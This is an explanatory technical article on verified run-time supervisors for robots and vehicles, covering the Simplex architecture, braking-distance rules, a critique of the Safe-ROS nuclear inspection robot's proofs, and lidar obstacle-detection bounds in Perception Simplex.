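Few developers can test a robot for eight years to confirm a collision rate of one in a million. With a verified supervisor they don't need to, because the proof holds no matter how often the rest of the software is wrong. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts a list.

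An engineer has two sorting programs, a slow one that is verified and a fast one that is too complex to verify. The fast program runs first. It can rearrange the list only through a small verified interface, which keeps it from adding, deleting or changing items. A checker then reads the result once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that even a person could do the fast program's job.

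The unverified perception, planning and control software that a robot's supervisor can override is called the supervised system. Before the supervisor lets a movement command through, it checks whether the robot could still avoid an accident after carrying the command out. If not, it makes the robot perform a fallback action, usually braking to a stop. This check is weaker than checking whether the command is correct, which the supervisor usually can't determine.

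### The proof by induction

A robot that has not hit anything yet may still be unable to avoid a crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The proof therefore uses the safe set $C$, the set of states from which the fallback action is certain to avoid the hazard.

Let $x_k$ be the state at step $k$ and $u_k$ the command. Let $w_k$ stand for everything the supervisor doesn't control, such as wheel slip or the movement of an obstacle. The next state is

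$$x_{k+1} = F(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad w_k \in W$$

where $W$ contains every disturbance within the stated bounds. The proof uses three facts:

1. The robot starts in $C$.
2. From any state in $C$, the fallback action leads to a state in $C$, for every $w$ in $W$.
3. The supervisor passes a command only if it leads to a state in $C$ for every $w$ in $W$. Otherwise it applies the fallback action.

Suppose the robot is in $C$ at step $k$. If the supervisor passes the command, the check guarantees that the robot is still in $C$ at step $k+1$. If it applies the fallback action, fact 2 guarantees the same. Since the robot started in $C$, it is in $C$ at every step, and no state in $C$ is a collision.

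The proof allows every possible command, so it holds whether the commands come from a good planner, a broken one or a random number generator. If an engineer attached a probability to each command, every run would still stay in $C$, so the probability of a collision is zero at any error rate, even if the errors are clustered. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change the supervised system.

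The basic algorithm assumes that each command leads to exactly one next state. For an uncertain system, the supervisor has to check every next state that the bounds allow.

### The braking rule

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a stationary obstacle at speed $v$, with a free distance $d$ ahead. Its brakes slow it at a rate $a$, and they take hold at most $L$ seconds after a distance measurement. Before the brakes take hold, the robot covers $vL$. While it slows down, it covers another $v^2/(2a)$. It stops in time if

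$$d > vL + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The supervisor has to intervene while braking can still keep the robot in the safe set. Braking preserved the invariant in the same way in the proof for the dynamic window algorithm.

A supervisor that measures the distance every $T$ seconds must also look one measurement ahead. Holding the speed $v$ until then uses up $vT$ of the free distance, so the supervisor may allow it only if

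$$d > v(L+T) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general form of this technique, which shrinks the safe set by the most the state can change in one time step.

For example, a rover might have a top speed of 3 metres per second and a lidar that scans every 0.1 seconds. If its brakes take hold 0.1 seconds after a scan and slow it at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 0.3 + 2.25 = 2.55 metres to stop from top speed. It covers another 0.3 metres between scans, so the supervisor brakes at the first scan that shows an obstacle 2.85 metres away or less.

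Solving the inequality for $v$ gives the highest speed the supervisor may allow at a given distance. With $R = L + T$, it is

$$v < -aR + \sqrt{a^2R^2 + 2ad}$$

| Free distance | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.07 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.64 m/s |
| 2 m | 2.46 m/s |
| 3 m | 3.09 m/s |

Six times the distance allows less than three times the speed, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

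The rule assumes the robot doesn't speed up before the brakes take hold. If it might, the supervisor must use the longer distance that Mitsch and colleagues proved sufficient for the dynamic window algorithm. Their condition for stationary obstacles reduces to this rule when the maximum acceleration is zero. At 2 metres per second, the rover needs 1.40 metres if it holds its speed and 1.63 metres if it might accelerate at 1 metre per second squared.

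### What has to be true

The proof has five premises besides a safe start. The next table shows what can happen if one fails while the others hold. In each case, the rover is driving at 3 metres per second and the supervisor orders it to brake at the last moment, when the measured distance is 2.55 metres.

| Premise | Example of a failure | Rover's speed on impact |
|---|---|---|
| The distance reading is correct | The reading is 30 cm too long | 1.1 m/s |
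| The delay is bounded | The brakes take hold 0.1 s late | 1.1 m/s |
| The brakes work | They have half their normal strength | 2.1 m/s |
| Obstacles move only within known limits | A "stationary" obstacle approaches at 1 m/s | 1.7 m/s |
| Nothing can bypass the supervisor | The planner's command reaches the motors anyway | 3 m/s |

An engineer can allow for errors in distance readings by subtracting the maximum error from every reading, but this works only if that maximum is correct. Perception Simplex, a later design, deals with supervisors whose own sensors miss things.

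The delay depends on the computer as well as the brakes. Mitsch and colleagues point out that without a time limit the robot would not be safe, because its control program might never run. An unverified program can keep the control program from running by using up the processor's time. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi suggest giving the safety program a higher priority, or counting the processor cycles that the other programs use, in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995).

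If a robot's brakes weaken, the model of the robot is no longer accurate. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a machine moves, so a supervisor designed for the intact machine may not work for the damaged one.

The supervisor must brake earlier if obstacles can move. At top speed, the rover can take up to 1.7 seconds to stop after the last scan at which it may continue. If obstacles can approach at 1 metre per second, the supervisor has to brake at 4.55 metres instead of 2.85. Even then, someone can walk into the stopped robot. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a stronger property, in which the robot stops far enough away for the obstacle to brake too. This requires an extra distance of $V^2/(2b_o) + \tau V$, where $V$ is the obstacle's maximum speed, $b_o$ is its braking power and $\tau$ is its reaction time.

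Sha and colleagues route all communication between the unverified programs and the machine's devices through the safety program, so that the unverified programs can't bypass it. The safety program must also run correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design protects a machine only from faults in the unverified controller.

### The three frames with a supervisor

The robot in the three-frame example collides only if its network labels all three frames "clear". Suppose the robot has a supervisor with its own distance sensor, and all the premises hold. After the third frame the robot still has room to stop, so it is in the safe set. If the network labels this frame "clear", the supervised system commands the robot to drive on. Driving on would take the robot out of the safe set, so the supervisor brakes.

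The only next state from Approach 3 is now Stopped, so no path leads to Collision, and a classical model checker will find that G ¬collision is true. At a miss rate of 1%, the chance of a collision falls from one in a million to zero. It is also zero if the network misses half of all frames, or every frame. The same holds for the network that never detects glass doors, as long as the supervisor's sensor detects them.

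### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version of this idea is the Simplex architecture, which pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a verified safe one and a rule for switching between them. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University originally developed it to upgrade control software without stopping the machine. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi describe a factory that never installed a process improvement that had worked in a pilot plant, because the last change to the control program had halted production and the line manager didn't want to risk another.

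Safety-critical systems often run copies of one program on several computers and follow the majority. Sha and colleagues observe that identical copies share the same design errors. Upgrades are also awkward, because a single improved copy is always outvoted, while a bug in a majority of the copies brings down the system. They therefore combined different programs that meet the same safety requirements. In their demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum. Audience members could put any bugs they liked into the control software while it ran, and the control could improve but not get worse.

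Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process. Sha (2001) made it a general principle in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which relies on a simple, dependable core and questions the common belief that diversity alone makes software more robust. Sha's 2008 paper cites the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that have over 25 years of service. The aircraft should stay within the range of states that the older control laws can handle.

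Later versions differ mainly in how they obtain the safe set. An engineer can calculate it in advance, but according to Hobbs and colleagues this is often infeasible for complex machines, or gives a set much smaller than necessary. The supervisor can instead simulate the fallback action in every cycle and check that the robot ends up somewhere safe. The supervisor in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) computes all the positions a car could reach and switches to the safe controller if any overlaps an obstacle or a position another car could reach.

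Even the backup controller can be unverified if a verified check accepts or rejects each way to safety it proposes. If the check rejects a proposal, the machine can still follow the last one that passed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that these run-time checks can replace proving the backup controller safe in advance. In one of their case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

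### Stopping, switching or correcting

Stopping is the simplest intervention to verify, because a robot at rest stays where it is. The Safe-ROS supervisor intervenes by stopping the robot. The drawback is that a stopped robot makes no progress until something restarts it.

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it needs a second controller that flies it to safety. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the unverified controller here, and the safety argument is the same as for a neural network. Pilots can turn the system off, which helped them trust it, but the guarantee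 holds only while the system is on.

A supervisor that switches controllers also needs a rule for switching back. If it returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the machine may flip rapidly between the two controllers and wear out its motors. The F-16 system keeps control until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Some designs have several backup controllers. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) arranges two in layers, and each takes over early enough to be guaranteed to achieve its own goal. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer switch among several backup controllers on a mobile robot, which gives the high-performance controller more room to operate.

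A supervisor can also change the command as little as possible. If $u_{des}$ is the command from the supervised system, it solves

$$u_{act} = \arg\min_{u} \|u - u_{des}\|^2 \quad \text{such that the robot stays in } C$$

Suppose the rover is 2 metres from a wall and its planner commands 3 metres per second. A stopping supervisor would brake to a standstill. A correcting supervisor would limit the speed to 2.46 metres per second and lower the limit as the rover approached the wall. Correcting usually requires more computation than switching, as well as a model of the robot's motion with known derivatives.

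Researchers disagree about which method is smoother. Hobbs and colleagues say that switching can cause abrupt changes in commands and that correction avoids them, but Jäger and colleagues list rapid back-and-forth commands as a disadvantage of correction.

### Two machines with neural networks

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built the architecture around neural networks on two real machines. In both, a program called a hypervisor divides one computer into two isolated parts. One part runs the network, and the other runs the supervisor and the safe controller. Only the second part can send commands to the motors, so the network cannot bypass the supervisor.

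One machine is a pendulum that has to stay upright on the end of a rotating arm. A network with 769 parameters balances it, and a simple linear controller serves as the backup. The state $x$ consists of two angles and their rates of change. The researchers approximated the safe set by an ellipsoid,

$$x^{T} P x < 1$$

where the matrix $P$ fixes its shape. If the value on the left reaches 1, the supervisor switches to the backup, and it returns control to the network only when the value has fallen below 0.1. In the published example, the network began to lose control after a strong push. The backup brought the pendulum back upright and the network resumed. The network's commands took up to 3.98 milliseconds to arrive in a control cycle of 4 milliseconds, which leaves almost no slack, but the supervisor also checks for missing commands and doesn't have to rely on the network being on time.

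The induction proof's guarantee does not fully hold for this pendulum, because fact 3 requires the supervisor to check the next state and this one checks the current state. A single bad command could in principle carry the pendulum out of the safe set. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, but they left out predicting the next state because the time limit is tight and their ellipsoid is smaller than the true safe set. They report that the problem never occurred in extensive experiments.

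The other machine is a four-wheeled rover that drives itself down a 20-metre corridor with two bends. The supervisor reduces the lidar scan to three distances, straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side, and doesn't use the camera. It compares the distances with three zones. It limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outer zone and 1 metre per second in the middle zone. In the inner zone it stops the rover, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again.

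The researchers tested the zones in several ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Drive at a wall or obstacle at close to the top speed of 3 m/s | The rover stopped without a collision |
| Throw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover | The supervisor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds |
| Double the network's speed commands to imitate a cyber-attack | The supervisor limited the speed several times, and the rover finished the course |

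These results show that the mechanism works, but they don't prove that it always will. The rover's wheels slip on the corridor floor, so the researchers set the zones by experiment instead of deriving them from a braking rule. They also made the side zones smaller than the frontal test suggested, because the corridor is only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. These zones were sufficient at the network's normal limit of 1 metre per second. A different floor could change the braking distance, and nobody has proved a value for that distance.

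### Run-time checks or proofs in advance?

Run-time supervision is central to the research agenda that Zheng and colleagues published in October 2026. They distinguish a controller's capability from its authority. A learned controller may propose any action, but it has authority to move the machine only while the supervisor's conditions hold.

They recommend starting with tasks whose results a separate program can check, such as verifying small guardrail components. The next steps are methods for combining guarantees about single components into a guarantee about the whole machine, and then complete autonomous systems with Simplex-style supervision. Direct verification of large learned models should expand only after that. They call proving things about unrestricted general-purpose models a "valuable grand challenge", but don't think safe use of a machine should wait for it.

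This order puts supervision ahead of proofs about the learned components, but some proofs are still needed in advance. The agenda requires a verified safe controller and verified conditions for the supervisor to enforce. It also says that a threshold found by testing is not a formal guarantee, and this applies to the rover's zones. Hobbs and colleagues intend run-time assurance to increase confidence in a machine's safety, but they still want some confidence in the main controller. A developer who deploys a bad controller and relies on the supervisor to catch its mistakes depends on the five premises far more often than one who deploys a good controller.

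## What was proved about the nuclear inspection robot?

The Safe-ROS supervisor is a program whose only rule is to stop the robot when an obstacle is too close. Benjumea and colleagues checked parts of it with two formal tools, then tested the whole robot in a simulator and a laboratory.

### The job and the robot

The robot's task is to regularly inspect a room that contains radioactive material. According to Taylor and Benjumea's *Nuclear Inspection Case Study*, it has to take high-quality pictures of specific locations while keeping people's exposure to radiation low. British nuclear regulation requires a safety claim, supported by arguments and evidence, for any operation of this kind. Taylor and Benjumea think a complete map is unlikely to exist in advance. The Safe-ROS prototype has an easier task because it loads a fixed map at the start.

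The robot is an AgileX Scout Mini, a small four-wheel-drive vehicle. According to AgileX's *SCOUT MINI Research and Development Kit and Pro User Manual* (2021), it is 63 centimetres long and 55 wide, weighs 20 kilograms and reaches 10.8 kilometres per hour. The Pro version carries a Velodyne VLP-16 lidar on top. The prototype's lidar topic is named `/velodyne_points`, which suggests that its lidar is also a Velodyne.

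Benjumea and colleagues chose to implement one requirement from an earlier list of safety requirements for this job. Under this requirement, the robot "must stop immediately" when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

### From the lidar to the wheels

A stop takes six steps, and the formal tools cover two of them:

| Step | What happens | Formal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lidar measures distances, and a node flattens them into `/scan` | None |
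| 2 | A Java program finds the shortest distance and reports `too_close` to the agent if it is below 0.05 metres | None |
| 3 | The agent runs its plan | Model check with AJPF |
| 4 | The Java program publishes `true` on the topic `/gwendolen_control` | None |
| 5 | The node `cmd_vel_interceptor` replaces velocity commands with zero | Dafny proof about a model of the node |
| 6 | The motors bring the wheels to a halt | None |

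The interceptor in step 5 is a small Python program between the planner and the motors. It forwards the commands from `move_base` unchanged as long as nobody has requested a stop.

The agent in step 3 has one plan, written in Gwendolen:

`+too_close : {True} <- stop_moving, +stopped;`

The event before the colon, the arrival of the belief `too_close`, triggers the plan. The braces contain a condition, and `True` means the plan applies whenever that event occurs. The steps to carry out come after the arrow. The agent performs the action `stop_moving`, which sends the stop signal, and then adds `stopped` to its beliefs.

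### From English to temporal logic

A model checker needs the requirement as a formula. Benjumea and colleagues obtained one with the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), a NASA program that translates restricted English into temporal logic. A FRET sentence has fields for scope, condition, component, probability, timing and response, in that order, with the word "shall" after the component. Most fields are optional. A requirement with no scope applies at all times, and the default timing is "eventually".

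Benjumea, Dennis and Farrell (2025), in *Towards Verifiable Safety for Autonomous Robots*, put the successive versions side by side:

| Version | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirement | On detecting an obstacle within 5 cm, the robot must stop immediately |
| FRET sentence | whenever too_close agilex_agent shall satisfy stopped |
| Temporal logic | G(too_close → F stopped) |
| Property for AJPF | G(B too_close → F B stopped) |

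In the last row, B again means "the agent believes".

The first translation replaced the distance with the name `too_close`. The number 0.05 is in the Java program, which neither formal tool examined. If a programmer had typed 0.005 by mistake, every proof would still have succeeded.

"Immediately" also became "eventually" in the formula, which therefore sets no deadline. FRET can express deadlines, but AJPF can't represent explicit times and doesn't support the "next step" operator of temporal logic. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a remedy from earlier work on vehicles driving in convoy, in which researchers extracted the agent's code to check real-time properties.

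### What the model check covers

The AJPF check runs without a lidar, so a Java class called the verification environment generates the agent's perceptions instead. The published version draws a random true-or-false value and gives the agent the perception `stopped` if the value is true. AJPF explores both outcomes. Benjumea and colleagues report that the property holds, meaning that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped.

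The agent adds the belief `stopped` itself, right after sending the stop signal, so the belief shows only that the agent sent the signal. The code for `stop_moving` publishes a message without waiting for confirmation. If the message got lost or the motors didn't respond, the agent would still believe that it had stopped, and the property would still be true.

Nothing in the printed plan later removes the belief `stopped` either. Suppose the robot stops for a barrel, somebody moves the barrel, and the robot drives on towards a wall. If the agent still believes `stopped` from the barrel, the property is already satisfied at the wall, even if the agent does nothing there.

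The printed verification environment raises a more basic doubt, because it never produces `too_close`. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. If the agent never comes to believe `too_close` during the check, the property holds vacuously, and an agent with no plans at all would pass too. The published code is an excerpt, and the full class may well generate `too_close` somewhere else, so the question is open. One more run of AJPF would settle it, with the property

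$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg B\,\mathit{too\_close}$$

If AJPF verifies this property, the original result is vacuous. A counterexample would show that the agent meets an obstacle in at least one execution, so the original result is not vacuous.

Archibald, Calder and colleagues describe a wider version of this problem in *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, where they note that most methods for verifying such agents cover only some of the environments an agent could meet. The unrestricted environment that Fisher and colleagues recommend avoids this, and here it would be tiny, because two perceptions that may each be present or absent give only four combinations per step. The property would almost certainly still hold, since the plan has only two steps and no condition that could block it.

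A reader can see this from the one line of code, so for a program this small, the model check mainly demonstrates the method. It is more valuable when an agent has many plans that can interfere with each other, like the satellite agent that tried to go to two places at once.

### Three proofs about the interceptor

For the interceptor, Benjumea and colleagues wrote a model in Dafny with the same logic as the Python node. The model stores one true-or-false value, `stop_requested`, and has three parts. Each part has a contract, and Dafny has to prove that the code fulfils it for every possible input:

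| Part | Contract |
|---|---|
| Constructor | A new interceptor starts with no stop requested |
| `stop_callback` | After a message on the control topic, `stop_requested` equals that message |
| `cmd_vel_callback` | If a stop is requested, the output is zero velocity; otherwise the output equals the input |

Dafny proved all three automatically. The third contract does the important work:

$$\mathit{stop\_requested} \Rightarrow \mathit{out} = (0,0,0), \qquad \neg\mathit{stop\_requested} \Rightarrow \mathit{out} = \mathit{msg}$$

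This part of Safe-ROS best supports the claim about probabilistic components, because the contract holds for every velocity command `move_base` might send. The second half also shows that the interceptor does not interfere with the robot in normal operation.

The proof covers the Dafny model, but the robot runs the Python node. The two were matched by hand, and the proof would still hold for the model if someone later changed the Python code. Dafny can compile its programs to Python, so a developer could narrow this gap by generating the node's core from the verified model.

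The model also omits the publishers and subscribers through which the node exchanges messages. In the model, `stop_callback` only records the stop request, and the interceptor sends a zero command when the next velocity command arrives. Suppose `move_base` commands half a metre per second and then crashes. The agent requests a stop, but no further velocity command arrives, so the modelled interceptor never sends a zero. Benjumea and colleagues wanted the property to cover "current and new velocity commands", but the contracts cover only new ones. On a real robot, the outcome would depend on whether the motor controller stops by itself when commands cease. Sending a zero as soon as the request arrives would avoid the problem, and Dafny could prove that the interceptor does so.

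### How does the robot start again?

The published descriptions of how a stop ends are inconsistent. In the text, Benjumea and colleagues write that the interceptor resumes forwarding commands when no new stop signals arrive, which would require some kind of timer. The Dafny model has no timer and clears `stop_requested` only when it receives the message `false`, but the printed Java code sends only `true`.

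If the Dafny model is accurate and the Java program never sends `false`, then once the robot stops, it stays stopped until somebody restarts the software. This would be safe as far as collisions go, but it would end the inspection.

If the Python node has a timer, the robot can continue, but the Dafny proof is about a different program. The timer would also create a new hazard, because the agent would have to keep renewing the stop signal while the robot stands a few centimetres from a barrel. The agent's plan starts when the belief `too_close` arrives and may not start again if the belief persists. The signals could then end while the barrel is still there, and the interceptor would pass on whatever `move_base` commanded next.

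The full source code may contain a release mechanism that the printed excerpts omit. Any release mechanism needs its own requirement, because the stopping requirement, which Benjumea and colleagues label R1, covers only how a stop begins. For example, the interceptor could be required to forward a nonzero command only if the latest scan shows enough free space.

### The simulation and the laboratory

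The tests are the only evidence that covers all six steps together. In the Gazebo simulator, the robot drove through a model of a nuclear storage room with walls and waste containers. It had to visit three inspection points and return to its starting position. The supervisor stopped the robot so often that Benjumea and colleagues had to adjust the settings of `move_base` to keep its paths out of unsafe areas. The supervisor still intervened several times, which they see as a sign that it is effective and necessary. The interventions are good evidence that the planner came too close to obstacles in this set-up, although a planner with better settings might have needed fewer of them.

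In the laboratory, the real robot drove among cones and barrels. The researchers moved some of these from their mapped positions before a run and others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold.

Benjumea and colleagues do not report the number of runs or stops, the speeds or the stopping distances. Without a count, the result puts no upper limit on the failure rate. Even ten successful stops out of ten would be compatible with a failure rate of about one in four at 95% confidence. The result also excludes any obstacle that the lidar missed. Missing an obstacle would not violate R1 either, because R1 applies only when the robot detects something.

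### Is five centimetres enough?

None of the proofs considers whether the robot can stop within 5 centimetres. The braking rule gives an answer once it has values for the deceleration $a$ and the delay $L$. Benjumea and colleagues publish neither, so the values here are only illustrative. With $a = 1$ metre per second squared, $L = 0.1$ seconds and a free distance $d$ of 0.05 metres, the highest safe speed is

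$$v = -aL + \sqrt{a^2L^2 + 2ad} = -0.1 + \sqrt{0.01 + 0.1} \approx 0.23 \text{ m/s}$$

This is about a sixth of walking speed. The Scout Mini can drive thirteen times as fast:

| Speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 1.5 cm |
| 0.23 m/s | 5 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 17.5 cm |
| 1 m/s | 60 cm |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.28 m |
| 3 m/s | 4.80 m |

At half a metre per second, the robot travels the full 5 centimetres during the delay and hits the obstacle before its brakes take hold. The table includes a row for 1.5 metres per second because the specification panel on AgileX's *SCOUT MINI* page lists that as the robot's speed, while the text beside it gives a maximum of 10 kilometres per hour. The 5-centimetre threshold is too short at either speed.

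The limit of 0.23 metres per second is optimistic because it assumes that a scan detects the obstacle at exactly 5 centimetres. If the lidar scans ten times a second, the default in ROS Index's *velodyne simulator*, the robot may get closer than that before a scan detects the obstacle, and the limit falls to 0.17. Measurement errors also lower the limit. Velodyne gives the VLP-16 a typical accuracy of ±3 centimetres, so an obstacle that appears to be 5 centimetres away may be only 2 centimetres away. The robot would then have to stay below 0.12 metres per second, even with perfectly timed scans.

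The agent never receives the robot's speed, and the interceptor doesn't limit it. `move_base` has its own speed settings, but it is unverified. A fixed distance threshold can keep the robot in a safe set only if something reliable also caps the speed. The interceptor could do this by reducing any commanded speed above the cap, and the proof would be about as easy as the existing ones.

The lidar may also be unable to measure distances as short as 5 centimetres. Safe-ROS uses the older ROS 1, whose Velodyne driver does not publish measurements below a set minimum range, according to ROS Wiki. In the ROS 2 version, the default minimum is 90 centimetres and the lowest permitted setting is 10, according to ROS Index's *velodyne_pointcloud* page. The simulated lidar also has a default minimum of 90 centimetres. In Gazebo, the beam can pass through objects closer than the minimum and measure the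 distance to whatever is behind them, according to a user's report on Bitbucket, *Laser scan penetrates objects within minimum range*. With such settings, the shortest distance in the scan could suddenly increase just as the robot got dangerously close to an object.

The lidar also measures from its own centre. The VLP-16 is 10.3 centimetres across, so a point 5 centimetres from its centre is still inside the housing. If the lidar sits in the middle of a Scout Mini, the robot's front edge is about 31 centimetres away from it. The printed Java code compares the shortest reading directly with 0.05, so with this arrangement the robot would hit a wall before the agent believed `too_close`.

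Yet the robot did stop in the tests, so the tested set-up must have differed from these defaults or from what the code appears to do. For example, the function that extracts the shortest distance might subtract the robot's dimensions. Benjumea and colleagues write that in the simulation the agent stopped the robot before it reached the safety threshold, which would be consistent with an effective distance of more than 5 centimetres.

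A larger threshold would solve most of these problems. With the default minimum range and a lidar in the middle of the robot, the robot can see obstacles no closer than about 59 centimetres from its front edge. If it braked at that distance, the same illustrative values would allow a speed of 0.99 metres per second, roughly four times the limit for 5 centimetres. However, the robot could no longer pass through narrow gaps.

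### A proof of concept

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They write that the AJPF result does not account for perception errors, message delays or uncertain actuators, so the guarantee applies mainly to the supervisor's internal decisions. They have not proved how the safety of the whole robot follows from the interaction between the supervisor and the navigation software. The operating system and the Docker container that the software runs in have no safety certification, and British nuclear licensees or regulators would have to accept the verification tools before anyone could use the robot on a site. Benjumea and colleagues say the two subsystems also share a computer and a lidar because of the resources available.

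These admissions are hard to reconcile with their statement that under a verified supervisor "critical safety properties are always preserved". Elsewhere in the study they claim only that verified supervision can reduce the risk of unsafe outcomes, and their evidence supports this weaker claim much better.

They present the work as a proof of concept. One of its aims was to show that an engineer can trace a single requirement from English through logic to running code. The study documents that whole path, which makes its gaps easy to find. They next plan to inject faults, run simulations designed for statistical analysis and carry out more physical trials.

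Benjumea and colleagues concede that a hardware cut-off could do everything the present supervisor does. They chose a reasoning agent because they want later versions to handle tasks that no simple cut-off can, such as driving back to a door after a fault. This is a reasonable argument for the design, since AJPF can check decisions such as whether to stop, wait or retreat. But a supervisor that drives the robot to a door needs the robot's position. If it gets the position from `amcl` and the route from `move_base`, it relies on the software it is supposed to guard against. Benjumea and colleagues suggest storing waypoints inside the safety system, where an independent verified module could use them to guide the robot back. That would replace the planner, but the module would still need a trustworthy estimate of the robot's position.

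## What if the supervisor depends on imperfect sensors too?

A supervisor can stop a robot in front of a barrel only if a sensor detects the barrel. Engineers add a supervisor because nobody can prove that the robot's perception works, so a supervisor that also depends on perception seems to have the same problem.

In Safe-ROS, for example, the supervisor relies on the same lidar as the navigation software. If the lidar misses the barrel, the robot hits it, even though everything Benjumea and colleagues proved about the agent and the interceptor remains true.

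The usual reply is that a supervisor needs much less information than a planner. A planner has to recognise a cyclist to predict where the cyclist will go, while a supervisor that only brakes has to determine whether something is in the way and how far off it is. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) built such a supervisor for self-driving cars in *Perception Simplex*, using an obstacle detector simple enough to analyse mathematically.

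### What a braking supervisor needs to know

Bansal and colleagues looked at four fatal crashes of cars under automated control. In three of them, the software failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash cushion in the car's path. In the fourth, the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. A supervisor that doesn't classify anything can't fail in this last way.

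It can do without classes because avoiding each obstacle is the same as avoiding all the occupied ground together. If $O_1, \dots, O_M$ are the areas that the obstacles occupy and $x$ is the car's position, then

$$x \notin O_1,\ \dots,\ x \notin O_M \iff x \notin O_1 \cup \dots \cup O_M$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on what the obstacles are or where one ends and the next begins.

Other sensing requirements are less demanding too. An object's height matters only for deciding whether the car fits underneath it, as with an overhead road sign. If a wall hides other traffic, the car only has to avoid the wall. Underestimating the distance to an obstacle only causes early braking, but overestimating it can cause a crash, so the supervisor needs an upper limit on how much its sensor can overestimate a distance.

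### Which obstacles is the lidar sure to detect?

The detector is an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering, whose main step is separating obstacles from the ground. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) derives the conditions under which this step is certain to succeed.

A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each tilted at a slightly different angle. If the lidar sits at height $H_L$ and laser $r$ points downwards at an angle $\xi_r$, its beam is at height

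$$H_r(D) = H_L - D\tan\xi_r$$

at a distance $D$. The algorithm goes through the measured points from the lowest beam upwards and calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next. On flat ground the slope is zero. If it changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm counts the new point as part of an obstacle.

The lidar in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of recordings from self-driving cars, sits 2.184 metres above the ground and has 64 lasers spread over 20 degrees. Suppose they are evenly spaced and a box stands 20 metres away:

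1. One beam hits the ground at 19.5 metres.
2. The next beam hits the box 6 centimetres above the ground. The line between the two points rises at 6.4 degrees, which is below the threshold, so the algorithm still counts the second point as ground.
3. The beam above that would hit the box at 17 centimetres. The line between the two points on the box is vertical, so the slope jumps from 6.4 to 90 degrees, and the algorithm detects an obstacle.

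The algorithm would miss a box 10 centimetres tall, which would be too low for the third beam, but is certain to detect a box 20 centimetres tall here.

The proof generalises this example. Two beams on an upright surface are always enough. The second slope is 90 degrees, so whatever the first slope was, at least one of the two changes is 45 degrees or more. One beam is enough if it hits high enough to make the first slope steeper than 10 degrees. Since the beams spread out with distance, the height needed for certain detection grows, and Bansal and colleagues summarise it as a straight line:

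$$\text{height} \ge a \cdot \text{distance} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. Other versions of the theorem cover leaning obstacles, sloping ground, and obstacles that start above the ground, such as a car's body. In the cases plotted for the Waymo lidar, the required height stayed below half a metre at distances up to 75 metres. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the bound to air taxis, using the simpler, more cautious rule that two consecutive points on an obstacle suffice.

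The theorems treat sensor noise as a bounded error. The lidar reports $y_i = R_i\epsilon_i$ instead of the true range $R_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ may be any number between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. The theorems then give the smallest and largest slope the algorithm could calculate. In the example, errors of up to 2 centimetres could shift the two points on the box by 4 centimetres relative to each other. This would reduce the slope between them from 90 degrees to about 70, still far above the threshold.

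No such bound exists for a large neural network that recognises obstacles in camera images. The lidar bound has conditions, though. Every beam must return from the first solid thing it hits, which excludes very reflective, very dark or transparent surfaces. At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle, so detecting anything closer than 6.7 metres requires a second, lower sensor. The obstacle must also be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which for the Waymo lidar means about 18 centimetres at 75 metres.

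The proof also doesn't cover the complete detector. Depth Clustering later groups points into objects and filters out noise, and the proof doesn't rule out one of these steps discarding a real obstacle.

### A speed limit from the detection bound

Perception Simplex runs the detector alongside Apollo, Baidu's software for self-driving cars. The supervisor compares its own list of obstacles with Apollo's. It brakes if Apollo has missed an obstacle that the car could hit before stopping, and it limits the car's speed.

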